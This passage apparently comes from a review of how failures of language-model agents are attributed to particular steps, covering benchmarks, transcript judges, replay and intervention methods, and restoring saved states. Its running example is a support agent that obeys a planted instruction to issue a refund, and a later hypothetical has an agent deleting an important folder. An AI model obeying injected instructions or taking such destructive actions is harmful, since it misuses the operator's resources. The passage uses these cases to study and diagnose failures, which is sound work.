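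Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, contains failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Each run is labelled with the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Judges have to identify both from the transcript. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models of the time found the right step in only 14.2 per cent of runs. *AgenTracer*, from the same period, reports that the accuracy of reasoning models was generally below 10 per cent.

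*Who&When Pro* (2026) is a larger benchmark, with 12,326 failed runs and labels based on interventions. It was built by replaying the start of a successful run exactly, inserting an error at one step and letting the agent continue. It includes only runs in which the error turned success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains.

Judges have scored much higher on part of this benchmark. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave three models 311 runs by an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 per cent and o3 in 56.3 per cent. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies, which scored each step on its own, found it in all 311. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found one. A reader would normally spot this by checking the earlier steps, which the classifier could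 not do.

The inserted errors were recognisable. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the faulty step because of how the developers had inserted the error. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7 per cent. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 points, so they had not relied much on where the reasoning stopped.

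Xu and Gao also examined a benchmark of 108 inserted errors and 55 failures that agents produced on their own. The table gives the percentage of failures in which each method found the faulty turn.

| Method | Inserted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees only the current turn | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The classifier and GPT-4.1 both score 50.3 per cent overall, but only because of the benchmark's particular mix of failures. The difference between the columns may come partly from the tasks, since every coding failure was inserted.

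Judges therefore score well above 14 per cent on newer benchmarks, although the scores are not directly comparable. Some of the early difficulty may have come from the labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several plausible causes, and that benchmarks accepting only one of them largely explain the earlier finding that models struggle. Judges may also improve when they can run code and tests. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5.2 Codex that could do so reached near-human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but not every model benefited from running code. Agreement with people is also a limited test, because people reading a transcript may mistake the place where a failure became visible for its cause.

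### Redrawing a step

Shah's method first restores the instructions, tools and full message history that the agent had when it chose a particular step, leaving all earlier steps unchanged. The program then draws a new action from the same policy and lets the agent continue to the end. Each run from a restored state is called a *continuation*. Because the agent may act differently each time, the program repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original result.

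Suppose the support agent obeys the planted instruction 60 per cent of the time and none of its other actions affect the refund. It obeyed in the original run.

| Step redrawn | Continuations that avoid the refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% |
| Decide to give the refund | 40% |
| Issue the refund | 0% |
| Write the confirmation | 0% |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as deciding to give the refund, because continuing from a redrawn look-up also redraws every later step, including the decision. Shah therefore blames the *point of commitment*, the latest step whose redrawing still has an effect distinguishable from zero. Here that is the decision.

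The rule can select a late step that did little damage. If an agent's chance of success falls from 90 to 10 per cent at step 3, and from 10 per cent to zero at step 20, the rule selects step 20. With only a few continuations, the developers might not detect the remaining 10 per cent chance, and the rule would select step 3. The selected step can therefore depend on how many continuations the developers run.

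### Failures that need two steps

Redrawing one step at a time also gives misleading totals when a failure needs two mistakes. In one of Shah's test cases, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong independently 30 per cent of the time. A third step has no effect. Fresh runs would fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time, but a run that keeps both original mistakes is certain to fail, so the two mistakes together raise the probability of failure by 0.91.

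Redrawing the earlier of the two steps also redraws the later one, and so lowers the probability of failure by 0.91. Redrawing only the later step lowers it by 0.7. These effects add up to 1.61, well over the 0.91 to be explained.

Shah divides the total using Shapley values, the same kind of average that split responsibility between the two vehicles at the snowy junction. Keeping one mistake in place and redrawing the other step raises the probability of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, an increase of 0.21. Keeping the other mistake as well raises it from 0.3 to 1, an increase of 0.7. Each step comes first in half of the possible orders, so its share is

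(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455.

Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for two of the steps and about zero for the third. It samples the possible orders of the steps because the number of combinations doubles with each extra step.

Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases like this one, where the correct answer was known. These tests show that the calculations work, but not whether the method can find the causes of real failures by language models.

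### Judges compared with restarts

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied replay to real software bugs and used the results to check transcript judges. They define the prefix value V(hₜ) as the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from its history after step t, within the steps it has left. The loss at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ).

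For the support agent, V is 0.4 at the start and after the look-up, and zero after the decision. The loss is zero for the look-up and 0.4 for the decision, so early irrelevant steps get no blame without the need for an extra rule.

In a failed run, the losses add up to the agent's initial chance of success, so Shen and colleagues treat them as shares of responsibility. These shares depend on the order of events. In Shah's two-mistake failure, the chance of success, V, falls from 0.91 to 0.7 and then to zero, so the earlier mistake gets 23 per cent and the later one 77 per cent. Shapley values would give each mistake half. The losses are more useful for deciding when to stop a run, but the equal split better reflects that either mistake would have been harmless alone.

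An agent built on Qwen3.6-27B tried to fix 150 bugs, eight times each. Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed attempts at bugs that the agent sometimes fixed. They used an average of 331 continuations per attempt, concentrating them where V seemed to fall most. They also asked GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 to mark the first mistake in each transcript.

Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step with the largest loss. The judges marked a step in 162 answers, and in 107 of those V did not fall at that step. In 43, the agent had already passed a point after which its chance of success was, with high confidence, below 15 per cent. The two GPT-6 judges also found a "mistake" in eight of ten successful runs. A person with a software background marked some of the same transcripts, and V did not fall at five of the ten steps that the researchers tested.

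The judges often looked in the wrong part of the run. In 35 of the 47 attempts, the largest loss came at or before the agent's first edit, usually while the agent was reading files and deciding what was wrong. In one attempt on the plotting library Matplotlib, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code. Of the 32 continuations run from before the search, 9 succeeded, compared with none of the 32 run from after it. The search looks harmless in a transcript, while a bad edit or a failed test is easy to notice.

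The figure of 7 in 188 makes the judges look worse than they are, because replay cannot reliably identify a single step either. In 30 of the 47 attempts, the agent's chances declined over several steps. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating the full procedure, it found the step with the largest loss only 28 per cent of the time. The tests of marked steps were also noisy. Most used only 16 continuations on each side, so they would miss a real fall from 30 to 20 per cent about a third of the time.

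The judges' answers were also poor guides to when to restart, even though this test doesn't require an exact match. On the affected bugs, the agent's expected success rate was 44 per cent. According to calculations from the measured values, restarting at the steps the judges marked would lower this by 3 to 8 percentage points, whereas abandoning a failing attempt once a fresh start offered clearly better odds would raise it to 57 per cent. The calculation favours the measured values because it assumes that they would never lead anyone to restart a run that was going to succeed. But in 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 per cent had it continued.

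### Conditions for identifying an effect by replay

Zhang's survey of credit assignment, which includes the example of the hidden variable that determines an agent's action, also sets out when replay works. Zhang proves that the average difference between two sets of continuations is an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if:

- both sets start from the same full state, including hidden conditions that affect the result;
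- both actions are possible in that state and have a consistent meaning;
- everything afterwards follows the same rules, including the agent's policy, the time limit, the scoring and the source of randomness.

The two sets don't have to share the same random numbers, since sharing them affects only how noisy the estimate is. But changing the alternative action, the later policy or the time limit changes which effect is being estimated. Shen and colleagues repeated part of their analysis for ten attempts, giving the agent its full allowance of steps instead of only the steps it had left. In four of the ten, the step with the largest loss moved by more than three places.

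These conditions identify an average over continuations from one saved state. They determine what would have happened in the original run only in special cases. For example, if failure was certain after the original action, the success rate under the alternative equals the probability of necessity.

The condition that both actions be possible is a form of overlap, and redrawing an action may not satisfy it. Suppose the delivery robot's managers restore the moment before it leaves the loading bay and redraw its choice of corridor, but the robot goes east every time. Redrawing the choice would then have no effect, even in the building where the robot's trolley breaks the vase, and the managers might conclude that the choice did not matter.

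A nearly deterministic policy causes the same problem. If an agent deletes an important folder in 999 of 1,000 draws, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it will delete the folder in all of 100 redraws. Redrawing measures how much the outcome depends on chance variation in the agent's choice, so it can miss the mistakes that an agent makes every time, which are often the ones its developers most need to fix.

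Because of this limit, Shen and colleagues left out bugs that an agent failed to fix in all eight attempts. Their agent failed every attempt at 28 of the 150 bugs, and a weaker agent failed every attempt at 65. V cannot fall measurably on these bugs because the chance of success is about zero from the start.

### Imposing a different action

To find the effect of an action that the agent always takes, someone has to impose a different one. Shah's program can force a chosen action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

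*DoVer* (2025) tests a model's explanation of why a team of agents failed by changing part of the run. As Bonagiri and colleagues describe it, the system splits a run wherever the agents made a new plan, and a model proposes an explanation from the log. The system then edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes the run to see whether the change helps. An explanation that sounds convincing can therefore fail the test. The evaluation covered web research and maths problems with GPT-4o and Qwen3, and model judges supplied some of the labels. Existing agent systems also needed considerable engineering work before they could save and restore states.

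CausalFlow tests every step except the last by replacing it, rather than starting from a judge's explanation. A model writes up to three corrected versions of the step, and the program inserts each one and works out what would follow. The step counts as responsible if any version turns failure into success. Across four benchmarks, Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent. The rate was 52.4 per cent for school maths problems and 21.9 per cent for hard questions that required web searches. On programming tasks it was 41.2 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent when a model criticised and rewrote its whole answer, though CausalFlow made smaller changes.

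On the two benchmarks that required web searches, the researchers identified these repairs by having a model predict whether the altered run would have succeeded, rather than by running the agent again. They checked 30 repairs from each benchmark by hand and estimated that 91 and 86 per cent were genuine. The model that wrote the corrections was also given the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate on the hard web questions by 21 percentage points, which suggests that most of those repairs depended on it.

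A successful repair does not prove that the repaired step caused the failure. An agent that went wrong at step 2 may recover if someone supplies the missing fact at step 9, even though step 9 was not at fault. If the later steps are random, the agent may also succeed by chance. For example, if an unaltered run has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding from that point, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one of three attempts will succeed. Developers can rule out this explanation by also running unaltered continuations.

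### Whether the restored state is the same

Replay depends on restoring the full state, and a saved copy can be incomplete without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested for this problem in an environment where tools fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states partway through a task, restored five copies of each and compared them with the original run as it continued.

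A starting value, called a seed, usually determines the sequence of random numbers a program uses. The restored copies used the same seed as the original run.

| Comparison | States that differed, 5% tool-failure rate | States that differed, 20% tool-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies with the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
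| Copies that also restored the position in the random sequence, with the original run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| States rebuilt by repeating the run from the start, with the original run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The copies started at the beginning of the random sequence, but the original run had already used part of it. The copies therefore agreed with one another but encountered different tool failures from the original run. Checking that the saved data were identical did not reveal the problem, because they did not include the position in the sequence.

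To estimate an average effect, the continuations only need to face tool failures at the right rate, so it may not matter if those failures differ from the original run's. But the continuations should not all use the same seed, because they would then draw on a single sequence of random numbers, and the estimate could look far more certain than it is. To find out what would have happened in the original run, the developers need to restore the random number generator's position in that run's sequence. Even then, an altered run that makes one extra tool call may get different random numbers from that point on.

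Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that the final grade never changed, because their program kept retrying until a tool worked. Checking only the final results would have missed every mismatch. They did not measure whether such mismatches change what a language model does. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on another company's computers. When they sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, none of the four comparable replies matched the original, whereas all 34 matched on a system they controlled.

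### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers who blame an agent's failure on something in its history should support the claim with an intervention. The researchers would restore a state from the run, remove or replace the suspected cause, and let the same agent continue. For example, they could correct an earlier error, attribute the same text to a different source, or substitute harmless text of the same length. A less demanding method, such as a transcript judge, would be acceptable if it had been validated on a representative set of such interventions.

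Researchers would also report how often restored runs match the original when nothing has been edited. They would state whether their claim requires an exact match or only the same distribution of results, and set the acceptable margin in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined earlier replay methods, including Causal Agent Replay, DoVer and *Who&When Pro*, and found none that reported a measured match rate of the kind its claims required.

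The standard is limited because editing only the history shows only how the agent responds to what it reads. If an earlier error also damaged a file, the corrected history would describe an undamaged file that no longer exists, so measuring the error's full effect requires going back to before it happened. The standard is also untested. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not apply it in either of the measurements they report, and they have not run the larger language-model experiment they outline.

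Shen and colleagues ran a similar check. They repeated every recorded command, compared its output and the changed files with the record, and discarded a run at the first mismatch. This removed 24 of 94 runs, because their output included values that changed each time. The results therefore apply only to reproducible runs. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and demonstrates the method with simulated tools, since restoring a saved conversation does not reverse a refund the customer has already received.
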